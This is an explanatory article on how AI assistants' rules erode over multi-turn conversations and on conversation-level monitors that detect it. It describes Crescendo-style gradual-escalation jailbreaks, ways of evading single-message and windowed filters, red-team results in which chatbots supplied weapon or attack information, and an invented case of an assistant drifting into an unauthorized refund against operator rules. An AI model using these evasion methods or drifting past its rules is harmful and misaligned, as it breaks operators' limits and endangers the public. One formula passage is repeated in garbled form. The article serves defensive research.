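# Monitoring whole conversations for gradual erosion of an AI assistant's rules

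## What is gradual erosion, and why do checks on single messages miss it?

A company that uses an AI assistant to answer customers is the assistant's operator, and it sets the assistant's rules in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that come before the conversation begins. An assistant can follow those rules at first and break them later. In gradual erosion, the assistant follows the rules less and less closely over many turns, where a turn is one user message and the assistant's reply. It may end up giving an unauthorized refund or, much more seriously, helping with a weapon. Many common safety checks can miss this because they judge one message at a time, and each message may look fine on its own. Researchers have therefore proposed conversation-level monitors, which take the conversation so far into account, as well as simpler measures such as repeating the rules or ending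 long conversations.

In an invented example, an online shop tells its assistant to refund purchases only within 30 days of delivery and to make no exceptions. In turn 1 a customer asks to return a coffee grinder that arrived 47 days ago, and the assistant correctly refuses. In turn 2 the customer explains that the box stood unopened for three weeks during a hospital stay. The assistant expresses sympathy and repeats the rule. In turn 3 the customer asks whether the deadline exists so that goods come back fit for resale, and the assistant says that this is one reason. In turn 4 the customer writes that the grinder is as good as new, and the assistant agrees that its condition wouldn't prevent a return. In turn 5 the customer asks whether the shop ever makes exceptions. The assistant answers, with no basis in its instructions, that staff sometimes take special circumstances into account. In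 turn 6 it agrees that a hospital stay could be one. In turn 7 the customer asks how an exception would work, and the assistant suggests counting the 30 days from when the box was opened, which would make this day 26. In turn 8 the customer says this sounds fair and asks the assistant to go ahead, and the assistant confirms a full refund.

No message in this exchange is abusive or touches on a forbidden subject, and a patient human clerk might have written most of the replies. But the shop has still paid out on a purchase that its rule excludes.

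### Two sources of erosion

It is unclear from the transcript whether the customer meant to get around the rule. The customer may have learned that assistants give in when requests come in small enough pieces. Or the customer may really have been in the hospital, explained the situation honestly, and accepted an offer the assistant came up with by itself.

In the first sense, gradual erosion is a gradual-escalation attack, a deliberate attempt to reach a forbidden result through steps that each look harmless. The best-known family of such attacks goes back to Crescendo, which Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan of Microsoft described in a 2024 paper. Attackers of this kind adapt, and *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for monitoring conversations against written rules, assumes an adversary who chooses each message based on the assistant's earlier replies.

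On the second reading it is unforced drift: erosion that happens in a long conversation without anyone trying to cause it. Drift need not involve any request for a favor. An assistant with instructions never to promise delivery dates might, after forty friendly turns about a kitchen renovation, tell the customer that the oven will arrive on Tuesday. (How often this happens, and how quickly, is a matter for the section on repeating the rules.)

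The operator bears the loss in both cases, but the evidence is in different places. Much of the research on monitors concerns attacks, and the monitors it proposes look for signs of an attacker. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that turns each user message into a list of numbers and updates a running estimate of the user's intent. If the user has no bad intent, that estimate has nothing to detect, however far the assistant has strayed. The monitor that Li and colleagues built does read the assistant's replies, but one of the facts it records is whether the user has established a harmful objective. A pattern that depends on that fact cannot match the conversation about the oven.

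A monitor built to catch drift can miss a deliberate attack. A monitor that raises an alarm when any reply conflicts with the system prompt would catch the promise of a Tuesday delivery. But it might never raise an alarm if an attacker collects permitted answers one by one and assembles them elsewhere, because each answer complies with the rules on its own. Monitors that watch for slow change over dozens of turns may also be too slow to catch an attack that takes only five.

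### Why one concession leads to the next

A language model writes its reply piece by piece, each time predicting what comes next from all the text before it. If *s* stands for the system prompt, *u* for a user message and *r* for a reply, the assistant's eighth reply is a draw from the probability distribution

P(r₈ | s, u₁, r₁, u₂, r₂, …, u₇, r₇, u₈).

The model's next reply depends on its seven earlier replies as well as the customer's words and the operator's rules. Models learn from text in which speakers mostly stay consistent, so after a run of accommodating replies, another is more likely than a sudden refusal.

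Albrethsen and colleagues use "recursive trust" to describe how an attack turns the model's own harmless replies into preparation for a later violation, an idea they trace to Crescendo. They also point to attacks modeled on the foot-in-the-door effect in psychology, in which people who have agreed to something small become more willing to agree to something larger. The analogy is useful if not taken too literally. A language model need not feel committed by an earlier promise, as a person may, because having the promise in the text is enough to influence it.

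In the refund case, the fifth reply is probably the decisive one. Until then, the only statement about exceptions in the conversation was the operator's, which ruled them out. The fifth reply added a more recent statement that contradicted it, in the assistant's own words. Turn 6 could then be about whether this customer qualified, and turn 7 about arithmetic. Each reply departs only a little from the one before it, but the last is far from the rule. The system prompt stays the same throughout, but it makes up a shrinking share of the text the model is continuing.

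By the same reasoning, an early refusal should help, since it stays in the text and makes further refusals more consistent with the conversation so far. So a long conversation does not necessarily make a model less likely to follow its rules, and some models do so better over several turns than when given single prompts.

### What a single-message filter cannot recover

The usual safeguard outside the assistant is a guard model, a separate language model trained to label messages or conversations as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known example. Operators can use a guard model as a single-message filter, which judges each message or reply without considering earlier turns.

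Such a filter bases its verdict on the current message alone or, in the version that Albrethsen and colleagues write down, on the current message and the reply just before it. They point out that this assumes the Markov property, meaning that the present step contains all the information the decision needs. That holds for a blunt request for something forbidden, but the customer's message in turn 8 contains almost none of that information. Another customer, whose grinder arrived twelve days ago, could send exactly the same words to accept a refund that the rule allows. Because the inputs are identical, the filter has to pass both customers or stop both. A stricter threshold would stop the honest customer too, and a larger or better-trained guard model would not help, because the fact that separates the two cases (47 days against 12) is not in the input.

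Checking the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages helps in some cases. For example, a filter can catch a reply that contains recognizable instructions for a weapon, whatever led up to it. But whether a reply confirming a refund breaks the rules depends on the customer. Single-message filters are weakest when a rule depends on something earlier in the conversation, or when several replies are acceptable individually but harmful together.

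According to Li and colleagues, most guard models judge messages or exchanges separately, and the results are then combined for the whole conversation. This works when an attacker is clumsy and several messages look faintly suspicious. It does little when the intent, as they describe it, is spread across the dialogue and is not present in any single message. If eight messages each score near zero, their average and maximum scores are near zero too. The scores also don't show how the messages relate to each other, for instance that turn 7 proposes a way around the rule stated in turn 1.

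Albrethsen and colleagues observe that an attacker can defeat a filter that checks a sliding window of the last few messages by spreading the attack over more turns than the window covers. In the refund case, a five-turn window would no longer include the delivery date by turn 8. Supplying the whole transcript solves this problem but requires more computation as the conversation grows. Li and colleagues doubt that it is enough, since a guard model can receive the full history and still give a verdict that ignores the order of events.

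### Measuring a detector

Researchers compare a filter with a monitor by running both on conversations already known to be attacks or harmless, then counting the results. The invented counts below describe a test with 100 attacks and 900 harmless conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless conversations | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are attacks, 80 of 125, or 64%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that the monitor flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which in the same table is 45 of 125, or 36%.

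Many papers report a single number, F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / 1.44 ≈ 0.71.

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, so a monitor cannot earn a good score by flagging nearly everything or nearly nothing. But precision and F1 also depend on how common attacks are in the test, and tests usually contain many. The test set of Albrethsen and colleagues holds 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations, so roughly one conversation in five is an attack. If a shop had 10 attacks among 10,000 harmless conversations, the monitor from the table, with the same recall and false-positive rate, would catch 8 attacks and raise 500 false alarms. Its precision would drop to 1.6% and its F1 to about 0.03. Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on how common attacks are, so they are safer to carry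 over from a published test to a real service.

None of these measures depends on when the monitor raises the alarm. A monitor that flags the refund conversation after the money has gone out still gets full credit in the table. The next section covers this problem.

### How public chatbots fared in 2026

Two organizations outside the AI companies tested leading assistants in 2026. Both measured how well the assistants resist gradual erosion, rather than how well a monitor detects it.

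The larger test comes from the networking company Cisco. In a May 27 report, *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, using 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks in conversations of several turns. They measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker got what they wanted. Across the models, it ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. For GPT-5.4, the rate was 2.74% with single prompts and 24.68% with multi-turn attacks. For Gemini 3 Pro, it was 18.10% and 73.35%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best single-prompt result, but 11.16% of the multi-turn attacks on it succeeded.

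All three of Amazon's Nova models did much better over several turns than on single prompts. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn failure rate in the test, although it failed on about a third of the single prompts. Switching on reasoning mode cut Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn failure rate from 88.30% to 43.47%. A model's failure rate on single prompts, whether low or high, is therefore a poor guide to how well it holds up in conversation.

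Conley and Chang tested the bare models, without the system prompts and content filters of a finished product, and their colleagues at Cisco had picked many of the prompts because they were known to work, so these percentages don't estimate how often a real user would succeed. They also don't isolate gradual escalation, which was one of five families of multi-turn attack in the comparison. Averaged over all the models, Crescendo-style attacks succeeded 20.04% of the time, the lowest rate of the five, and role-play had the highest at 29.89%.

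In July the Wall Street Journal reported that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversations around the restrictions. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* repeats the story and gives a range of 8% to 88% across 15 models. That matches the May report, so the two should not be counted as separate confirmations. In an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*.

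The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran the second test. In spring 2026, its staff tried ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, reports that each produced usable information for an attack in less than 12 hours, two for a bombing and two for an assault on the electrical grid. GAO checked the plans with outside experts. It acknowledges that the information was not new, but says the danger is that the platforms compiled it in hours, when the work would otherwise take weeks or months.

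GAO ran the test only once per platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), so it is weak evidence of how often the safeguards fail. The companies say they have strengthened their safeguards since. They also objected, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), that GAO had no control group to show what a search engine would have turned up. That is a fair complaint about how much the chatbots added, but it doesn't change the finding that their safeguards failed. GAO has described its techniques only as common, so outsiders can't tell whether they included gradual escalation.

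GAO found that the safeguards responded to the prompts in every case, by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but the testers still got their plans. Raw Story reports that one platform locked the testers' account only after providing the information.

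## What should a monitor detect, and by which turn?

An alarm that comes too late, like the account lock in GAO's test, doesn't prevent the harm. Judging a monitor fairly requires knowing what event it should detect and the last turn at which an alarm still helps, but researchers disagree about both.

### Intentions, replies and whole conversations

A monitor can try to detect what the user intends, what the assistant has just said, or what the whole conversation has made possible.

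Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a model to assess the user's intentions before each reply. The model lists signs of manipulation, such as a claim of authority or a task split into small parts. It then makes the best case that the user is honest and the best case that the user is an attacker, and scores each from 1 to 10. Last, it grades the risk from 1 to 5. It answers normally at 1 or 2, answers cautiously at 3, and refuses at 4 or 5. An attacker may have bad intentions from the first message, so this kind of monitor could in principle act before any harm is done. But nobody can observe an intention directly, and the model learned from judgments supplied by another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

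The assistant's latest reply is easier to check, because the text is there to read, but it may not reveal an attacker who is collecting harmless answers.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines a kind of harm that belongs to the conversation as a whole. The definition has three conditions: the conversation violates a policy, every turn scores below the threshold of a single-message filter, and a monitor that uses the history can score the conversation above its own threshold. Whether a conversation meets these conditions depends partly on the filter, since a stricter one might flag one of the turns.

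By turn 8 of the refund conversation, only the conversation as a whole shows that a rule has been broken.

### Does a failed attempt count as an attack?

A user might ask for forbidden help ten times and be refused every time. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) points out that datasets label such conversations differently. Some use attempt labels, which mark a conversation as an attack if the user shows malicious intent at any point. Others use success labels, which require the assistant to have produced disallowed content.

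The choice can reverse a comparison. In an invented test with 900 harmless conversations, 60 failed attacks and 40 successful ones, a reply monitor flags only the 40 successes and an intent monitor flags all 100 attacks. If the success labels put failed attacks in the harmless group, the results are:

| | Attempt labels | Success labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reply monitor | Recall 40%, false-positive rate 0% | Recall 100%, false-positive rate 0% |
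| Intent monitor | Recall 100%, false-positive rate 0% | Recall 100%, false-positive rate 6.25% |

The intent monitor wins with attempt labels and the reply monitor wins with success labels, although neither has changed a single alarm.

Test sets can mix the two. Hu and colleagues trained their detector on success labels, but their benchmark combines 24 sources and keeps each dataset's own definition. They also remove the assistant's final reply at test time. If the harmful content first appears in that reply, the detector has to predict success from the conversation before it.

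Mishra and colleagues explain that all 1,800 conversations in CoSafe are attacks, with gradual ones labeled positive and direct ones negative. A "false positive" is therefore still an attack. Every gradual attack has three user turns and every direct attack has one, so a program could get a perfect score by counting turns. For this reason, they use CoSafe only as a secondary check.

An operator deciding whether to suspend an account may care about any attempted attack. But researchers need successful attacks to measure whether an alarm came in time, because a failed attack has no moment of success to compare with the time of the alarm.

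### The compliance point and detection lead

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, call that moment the compliance point, *c*. Three safety classifiers judge each of the assistant's replies, and *c* is the first turn at which at least two of them call the reply harmful. The detection lead is the number of turns by which the first alarm precedes it:

detection lead = c − alarm turn.

If the assistant complies at turn 6, alarms at turns 4, 6 and 8 have leads of 2, 0 and −2 turns. Whether a lead of 0 is good enough depends on when the monitor runs. SafeDream raises any alarm before the assistant replies, so an alarm at turn 6 can still stop the harmful answer. The monitor in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) runs after each completed turn, and an attack counts as intercepted only if the warning comes before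 the turn at which the assistant fails.

The lead also depends heavily on how researchers choose *c*. SafeDream's average lead on its main benchmark is 1.11 turns when two of the three classifiers must agree, but −1.53 when one is enough, because the compliance point moves earlier. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed test for a successful jailbreak, meaning an attack that gets a model past its safety training. Some studies judge only the final reply, while others look for a harmful reply anywhere in the conversation.

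Their three classifiers process each reply without the earlier conversation. They would have no basis for flagging the confirmation of a coffee-grinder refund, so a shop would need a judge that is given its rules and the delivery date. Even then, *c* would be debatable, because the assistant said at turn 5 that exceptions were possible but granted the refund at turn 8. An alarm at turn 6 would have a lead of −1 if *c* is 5 and 2 if *c* is 8.

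### The closure turn

*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses attacks assembled from individually harmless answers by looking for the turn at which the combined information is enough to cause harm. Its monitor, TurnGate, checks each drafted reply before the user sees it, then passes or blocks it.

Let *g* be a harmful goal, and let x_t contain the conversation delivered before turn *t*, the user's new message and the drafted reply. Suff(x_t, g) equals 1 if a capable person could achieve *g* with the information in x_t, and 0 otherwise. The closure turn is the first turn at which it equals 1:

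t* = min{ t : Suff(x_t, g) = 1 }.

If that never happens, t* is infinite. This covers harmless conversations as well as attacks that never obtain enough.

The closure turn depends on the assistant's replies as well as the user's questions. Suppose a user asks two assistants the same six questions. One gives only general answers, so t* is infinite. The other supplies the last working detail in its sixth reply, so t* is 6. A monitor that reads only the user's messages can't distinguish the two cases, because its input is identical. In practice the questions would soon diverge, because attackers adapt to the replies.

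Shen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a conversation that moves in three turns from protecting cryptocurrency payments to building a fake website that steals them. A monitor limited to the user's messages blocked the conversation at turn 2, when the assistant was still explaining defenses. It also blocked a harmless discussion of the sociology of drug trafficking. Because these two examples were chosen, they illustrate the weakness but don't show how common it is.

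Closure and compliance can come in either order. If a clearly harmful reply leaves out an essential step, *c* comes before t*. If every reply looks acceptable but the collection is dangerous, t* is finite and there is no compliance point. The closure turn is less useful for the refund, where the harm comes from what the assistant does rather than what the customer learns.

The location of t* is also an estimate. An experienced chemist needs fewer answers than a beginner, so the same conversation can reach closure earlier for the chemist. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the choice of judge also matters. They had a second language model confirm that the information was sufficient at t* and insufficient one turn earlier. The judges are given the harmful goal when they assign these labels, but TurnGate has to work without it.

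### The cost of stopping too early or too late

A monitor that blocks every conversation at turn 1 stops every attack and makes the assistant useless. Shen and colleagues treat the choice as a stopping problem, in which the monitor decides at each turn whether to block or let the conversation continue. Let η be the turn at which it blocks, with η = ∞ if it never does. A monitor's decision policy, π, then has the value

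A monitor π should raise an alarm at turn t*, the first turn that warrants one, and stay silent if no turn does (t* = ∞). If η is the turn when it raises the alarm, with η = ∞ if it never does, its expected score is J(π) = E[ u_ben · 1(t* = ∞, η = ∞) + u_hit · 1(t* < ∞, η = t*) − k_fp · 1(t* = ∞, η < ∞) − k_miss · 1(t* < ∞, η > t*) − k_early · (1 − φ(η; t*)) · 1(t* < ∞, η < t*) ]. The monitor earns u_ben for staying silent throughout a benign conversation and u_hit for an alarm exactly at t*. The penalty is k_fp for an alarm in a benign conversation, k_miss for a late or missing alarm, and k_early · (1 − φ(η; t*)) for an early one.

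E is the average over conversations, and 1(…) equals 1 when the conditions in the brackets hold and 0 when they don't. Only one of the five terms applies to any conversation. The monitor gains u_ben for letting a harmless conversation finish and u_hit for blocking an attack exactly at t*. It loses k_fp for a false alarm and k_miss for letting an attack continue past t*. It loses some part of k_early for blocking an attack before t*, and φ, a number from 0 to 1, determines how much of that penalty to waive.

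Shen and colleagues try three versions of φ for early blocks. φ₁ is always 0, φ₂ is η/t*, and φ₃ is (η/t*)². If t* is turn 6, the three rules give these scores:

| Alarm turn | Result | Score with φ₁ | Score with φ₂ | Score with φ₃ | Effect on J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Early block | 0 | 3/6 = 0.50 | (3/6)² = 0.25 | Lose 1.00, 0.50 or 0.75 times k_early |
| 6 | Block at closure | 1 | 1 | 1 | Gain u_hit |
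| 7 | Miss | 0 | 0 | 0 | Lose k_miss |

With φ₁, the alarm at turn 3 scores no better than the one at turn 7, although the earlier alarm prevented the harm. J can still differ between the two if k_miss is larger than k_early. Shen and colleagues end every harmful conversation in their dataset at t*, so the alarm at turn 7 could not occur there. As a result, a monitor that would have reacted one turn late gets the same result on their dataset as one that would never have reacted.

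Detection lead would rank these alarms differently. If the compliance point is also turn 6, their leads are 3, 0 and −1, so the alarm at turn 3 ranks best. The rankings differ because they treat the harm of an early block differently. When the user is an attacker, withholding three harmless answers does little damage. Shen and colleagues worry that honest users ask the same opening questions, and that a monitor quick to block attackers will block them too. That harm is real, but J already penalizes it through k_fp. The extra penalty for early blocks makes most sense if the harmless conversations used in training include too few of those honest openings.

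The rewards and penalties also determine how certain a monitor should be before it blocks. In a simplified case, the drafted reply either completes an attack, with probability *p*, or belongs to a harmless conversation that would otherwise finish without interruption. Comparing the value of blocking with the value of passing shows that the monitor should block when

p > (u_ben + k_fp) / (u_ben + k_fp + u_hit + k_miss).

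Suppose both rewards are 1 and the penalty for a false alarm is 5. A shop that sets the penalty for wrongly granting a refund at 1 should block when *p* is above 6/8, or 75%. A chemistry service that sets the penalty for a miss at 100 should block when *p* is above 6/107, or about 6%. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why two operators could reasonably choose very different thresholds for the same monitor.

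### Why average detection times can mislead

Many studies report a simpler measure of timing, the mean number of turns before a monitor raises an alarm. In a comparison by Albrethsen and colleagues, the guard model Qwen3Guard was fastest, averaging 3.12 turns, but caught only 36% of the attacks. DeepContext averaged 4.24 turns and caught 83%. Albrethsen and colleagues say Qwen3Guard's average is artificially low because the model mostly detects obvious attacks.

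Averaging the detection turn over only the attacks a monitor catches can make a better monitor look worse. For example, out of ten attacks, monitor A might catch four at turn 2 and miss the rest, for an average of 2. Monitor B might catch the same four at turn 2 and four others at turn 6, for an average of 4. B's average is twice as high, even though it catches four more attacks and is just as fast on the ones A catches.

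One remedy is to give each missed attack a late detection turn. If every miss in the DeepContext comparison is counted as a detection at turn 8, one turn past the median length of the attacks, Qwen3Guard's average rises to about 6.2 turns and DeepContext's to about 4.9. The choice of turn 8 is arbitrary, but DeepContext has the lower average for any value above about 5.1. Researchers could avoid the choice by reporting the share of all attacks detected by the end of each turn.

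Detection lead has the same problem. Yan and colleagues' formula averages the lead over all attacks but leaves it undefined for attacks that never trigger an alarm. Lin and colleagues average only over attacks that their monitor warned of in time, and they also report the share of attacks this covers. Their monitor warned of 88.3% of attacks in time, with an average lead of 2.41 turns, and raised false alarms on 12.3% of harmless conversations.

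All three figures are necessary because a monitor can warn earlier by raising more alarms. When Lin and colleagues lowered the warning threshold from 0.7 to 0.3, the average lead grew from 2.07 to 3.32 turns, but the false-positive rate also rose from 9.8% to 18.6%.

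## How well does a classifier that reads the whole conversation work?

The simplest conversation-level monitor is an ordinary guard model that receives the full transcript after every turn. If the operator includes the system prompt, the model's input at turn 8 of the refund conversation contains everything needed to judge it: the 30-day rule, the delivery date and each of the assistant's concessions. But rereading the transcript takes more compute as the conversation grows, and many guard models use the extra text poorly.

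### The cost of rereading

Guard models are usually transformers, which process text as tokens (words or parts of words) and use a mechanism called attention to compare the tokens with each other. For a text of *N* tokens, each layer of the model makes about N² comparisons, so doubling the length quadruples the work. Hu and colleagues give the example of 24 messages of 256 tokens each. They count every message as a turn, so this is a conversation of 12 user messages and 12 replies. Joined together, the messages come to 6,144 tokens, and each layer makes

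6,144² = 37,748,736

comparisons. Processing the 24 messages separately would take 24 × 256² = 1,572,864, one twenty-fourth as many. A monitor that started from scratch after every message would make about 321 million comparisons per layer by the end of the conversation, although it can avoid much of this by storing its earlier computations.

These figures overstate the problem for conversations of ordinary length. The rest of a transformer's computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, and in a large guard model it still accounts for most of the computation at 6,000 tokens. In Albrethsen and colleagues' own timings, Llama Guard 4 took 43 milliseconds per turn and Qwen3Guard took 64, although they call the full-transcript approach unscalable for real-time use. For a third model, Granite Guardian, they give 125 milliseconds in a table and 1,430 in their discussion. Most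 of their test conversations were short. The quadratic growth in computation matters more when users paste in long documents or keep one conversation going for days.

### Why more history can make the verdict worse

Albrethsen and colleagues also tested whether the full history helps. They ran four language models on the same 1,010 conversations, once with everything said so far and once with only the last five turns.

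| Model | F1 with full history | F1 with last five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Three of the four did worse with the full history, and none did better. Albrethsen and colleagues attribute this to dilution, meaning that the harmless early turns of an attack make up most of the transcript, so the few suspicious passages carry less weight in the verdict.

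Dilution is easiest to see in a classifier that scores every token and averages the scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested one that missed 13.7% of short cyberattack requests, but 99.1% of similar requests placed in prompts filled with hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code. Guard models don't average so crudely, and customer conversations are far shorter, so dilution should be milder when guard models monitor them.

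The test by Albrethsen and colleagues is suggestive but not conclusive. Half of its harmless conversations had four turns or fewer, so they fit entirely within the five-turn window. The differences in F1 must come from the longer conversations, and Granite Guardian's drop of 0.02 could easily be chance. We also can't tell from F1 whether the longer history led to more missed attacks, as we would expect from dilution, or to more false alarms. The researchers work for Highflame, which developed DeepContext, the competing monitor they were testing.

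Mishra and colleagues got a very different result for the Qwen3Guard model family, which caught only 36% of the attacks in the DeepContext comparison. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). With full transcripts of conversations written by people, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 and a small version of Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695. The two comparisons used different datasets and different measures. AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so a guard model can rank nearly every attack above nearly every harmless conversation and still miss most attacks because its threshold is too high. An operator who tried such a model with its default settings might wrongly conclude that it couldn't understand long conversations.

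Training a classifier on labeled multi-turn dialogues also makes a large difference. Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, placed a moderator between the user and the assistant. The moderator reads the dialogue and, if it finds a risk, adds a warning to the user's message before the assistant sees it. Without a moderator, three kinds of multi-turn attack succeeded against GPT-4.1 83.3% of the time on average. Five existing moderators, all given whole dialogues, reduced this only to between 66.0% and 79.3%. Kuo and colleagues then trained the smallest of the five, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 2,177 dialogues that people had labeled turn by turn. This lowered the attack success rate with that moderator from 79.3% to 40.7%.

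With the moderator, Crescendo's success rate fell from 88% to 18%, but that of X-Teaming, an automated attack that plans and revises its approach, fell only from 100% to 90%. These figures depend partly on whether GPT-4.1 acted on the warnings, since the moderator couldn't block anything. GPT-4.1's score on a general knowledge test fell from 91.3% to 87.2%, perhaps because the moderator attached warnings to some harmless questions.

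### What a fixed window loses

A monitor that reads only the last few turns uses a constant amount of compute per check and limits dilution, but it loses whatever was established earlier, such as the delivery date in the refund conversation or an agreed code. Hu and colleagues' benchmark includes attacks in which the user first assigns new meanings to ordinary words and then uses those words in later requests. These requests look innocent once the monitor can no longer see the definitions. Earlier refusals can also drop out of view, which leaves the monitor unable to distinguish a tenth attempt at the same forbidden request from a first.

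Operators can keep the system prompt in every window because they know in advance that it matters, but they can't do the same for facts the user supplies during the conversation.

A comparison in Hu and colleagues' paper suggests that missing messages are only part of the difficulty, since supplying them did little for a model without special training in how to relate them. They had Llama 3.3 70B, a general-purpose model, classify conversations from their last four messages. It caught 36.2% of attacks and flagged 3.4% of harmless conversations. They then gave the same model the whole conversation and asked it three separate questions, about the user's intent, the potential harm and known attack patterns. When at least two of the three answers had to be positive, it caught 37.0% of attacks. When one was enough, it caught 47.1% but flagged 5.8% of harmless conversations. The instructions changed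 along with the amount of text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the whole conversation.

### Reading the messages separately, then together

Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler built a two-level detector that covers more of the conversation without joining all of it into one text.

At the first level, a small language model with 278 million parameters processes each message separately, along with a marker for whether the user or the assistant wrote it. It summarizes the message as a list of 768 numbers and produces a similar list for each token. No information passes between messages at this stage, so the customer's "go ahead" in turn 8 gets the same summary whether the grinder arrived 12 or 47 days ago.

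The second level is a four-layer network. Its input is the sequence of summaries, each tagged with its position and speaker, plus an extra slot that collects evidence about the conversation as a whole. In each layer, attention first compares the summaries with each other, so the detector can notice relationships such as a return to a subject the assistant refused to discuss several messages earlier. With 24 summaries and the extra slot, this step takes only 25² = 625 comparisons.

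A summary may leave out a detail that matters, so each layer then compares the 25 slots with the stored numbers for all 6,144 tokens, which takes another 153,600 comparisons. Including the first level, one layer of each kind takes under 5% of the 37.7 million comparisons needed for the joined transcript. Finally, the detector combines the slots, giving some messages more weight than others, and calculates a probability that the conversation is an attack. It raises an alarm at 50% or more.

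Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, of which 48,339 were attacks. In about half of the attacks, the user disguised a harmful request as journalism, scholarship, fiction or something similar. Only about a tenth of the attacks began on a harmless subject and moved toward a harmful one over 6 to 34 messages. The harmless conversations included some that resembled attacks in their length, polite follow-up questions or growing complexity.

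### How much of the result comes from the design?

The benchmark contains 14,038 conversations, 5,856 of them attacks. Hu and colleagues removed any conversation that shared its opening or closing messages with one in the training set. They also tested versions of the detector with parts removed.

| Classifier | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Without the second look at words | 90.8% | 5.1% |
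| Without comparison between summaries | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Plain average of the summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |

Comparing the summaries matters most for catching attacks, and recall falls by almost 14 points without that step. The second look at words mainly prevents false alarms. Without it, they rise from about 230 to about 415 among the 8,182 harmless conversations, probably because many ordinary lessons and technical discussions also build up step by step. The second look adds only 1.3 points of recall, which may be noise. When Hu and colleagues varied the number of layers from one to five, recall moved between 89.8% and 92.1% with no steady trend.

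Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest general-purpose model tested, missed more than twice as many attacks as the full detector and raised about twice as many false alarms. The version that simply averages the summaries performed almost as well as the full detector, with slightly lower recall and fewer false alarms, even though it cannot represent the order of events or how one message relates to another. It was trained on the same data as the full detector, while Opus had no training for this benchmark. A good part of the detector's advantage over Opus therefore seems to come from training on similar conversations rather than from its two-level design.

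The training and test conversations are similar. Both sets include harmless conversations from the same four public chat collections, which supply 81% of the harmless conversations in the benchmark. Hu and colleagues generated more than half of the test attacks (3,211 of 5,856) synthetically to cover tactics that existing collections lacked. Removing duplicates prevents the detector from recognizing a conversation it has already seen, but it could still recognize the style of a generator. A test on attacks collected later, by people with no connection to Zscaler, would be much more informative.

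The detector also keeps only the most recent 24 messages, so in a longer conversation it acts as a wide sliding window. The first customer message in the refund case would drop out after 12 full turns. The detector cuts each message to 256 tokens, or roughly 190 English words, and many assistant replies are longer than that. Its input doesn't include a system prompt, and it was trained to recognize conversations in which an assistant produces harmful content, so it has no basis for flagging an unauthorized refund.

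Hu and colleagues define an early alarm as the first message at which the probability crosses the threshold. However, their results are for one verdict per conversation, so they don't show how early the alarm would come. An operator could run the detector after every message, but it would then have many chances, rather than one, to flag each harmless conversation, and the share flagged at least once would probably exceed 2.8%.

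### Anthropic's staged classifier

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has published results from a context-aware classifier on real traffic. The classifier looks only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. It used one classifier for the user's input and another for the assistant's output, both trained on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution," a written account of what is allowed and what is forbidden.

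*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past classifiers that checked the user's message and the model's reply separately. Some scattered fragments of a harmful request across a long, harmless-looking input. Others got the model to answer in a code that a classifier couldn't interpret without seeing the question. Each half of the exchange could pass on its own, although the two together were clearly harmful. The new exchange classifier checks the user's message and then keeps checking the reply as the model writes it, with the conversation as context.

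Reading the whole conversation was safer but took 50% more compute, so Cunningham and colleagues divided the work into stages. In the first staged version, a small classifier checks everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a classifier three times its size. The small one can be oversensitive because its flags lead to a closer check, not a refusal. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the pair uses about 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units.

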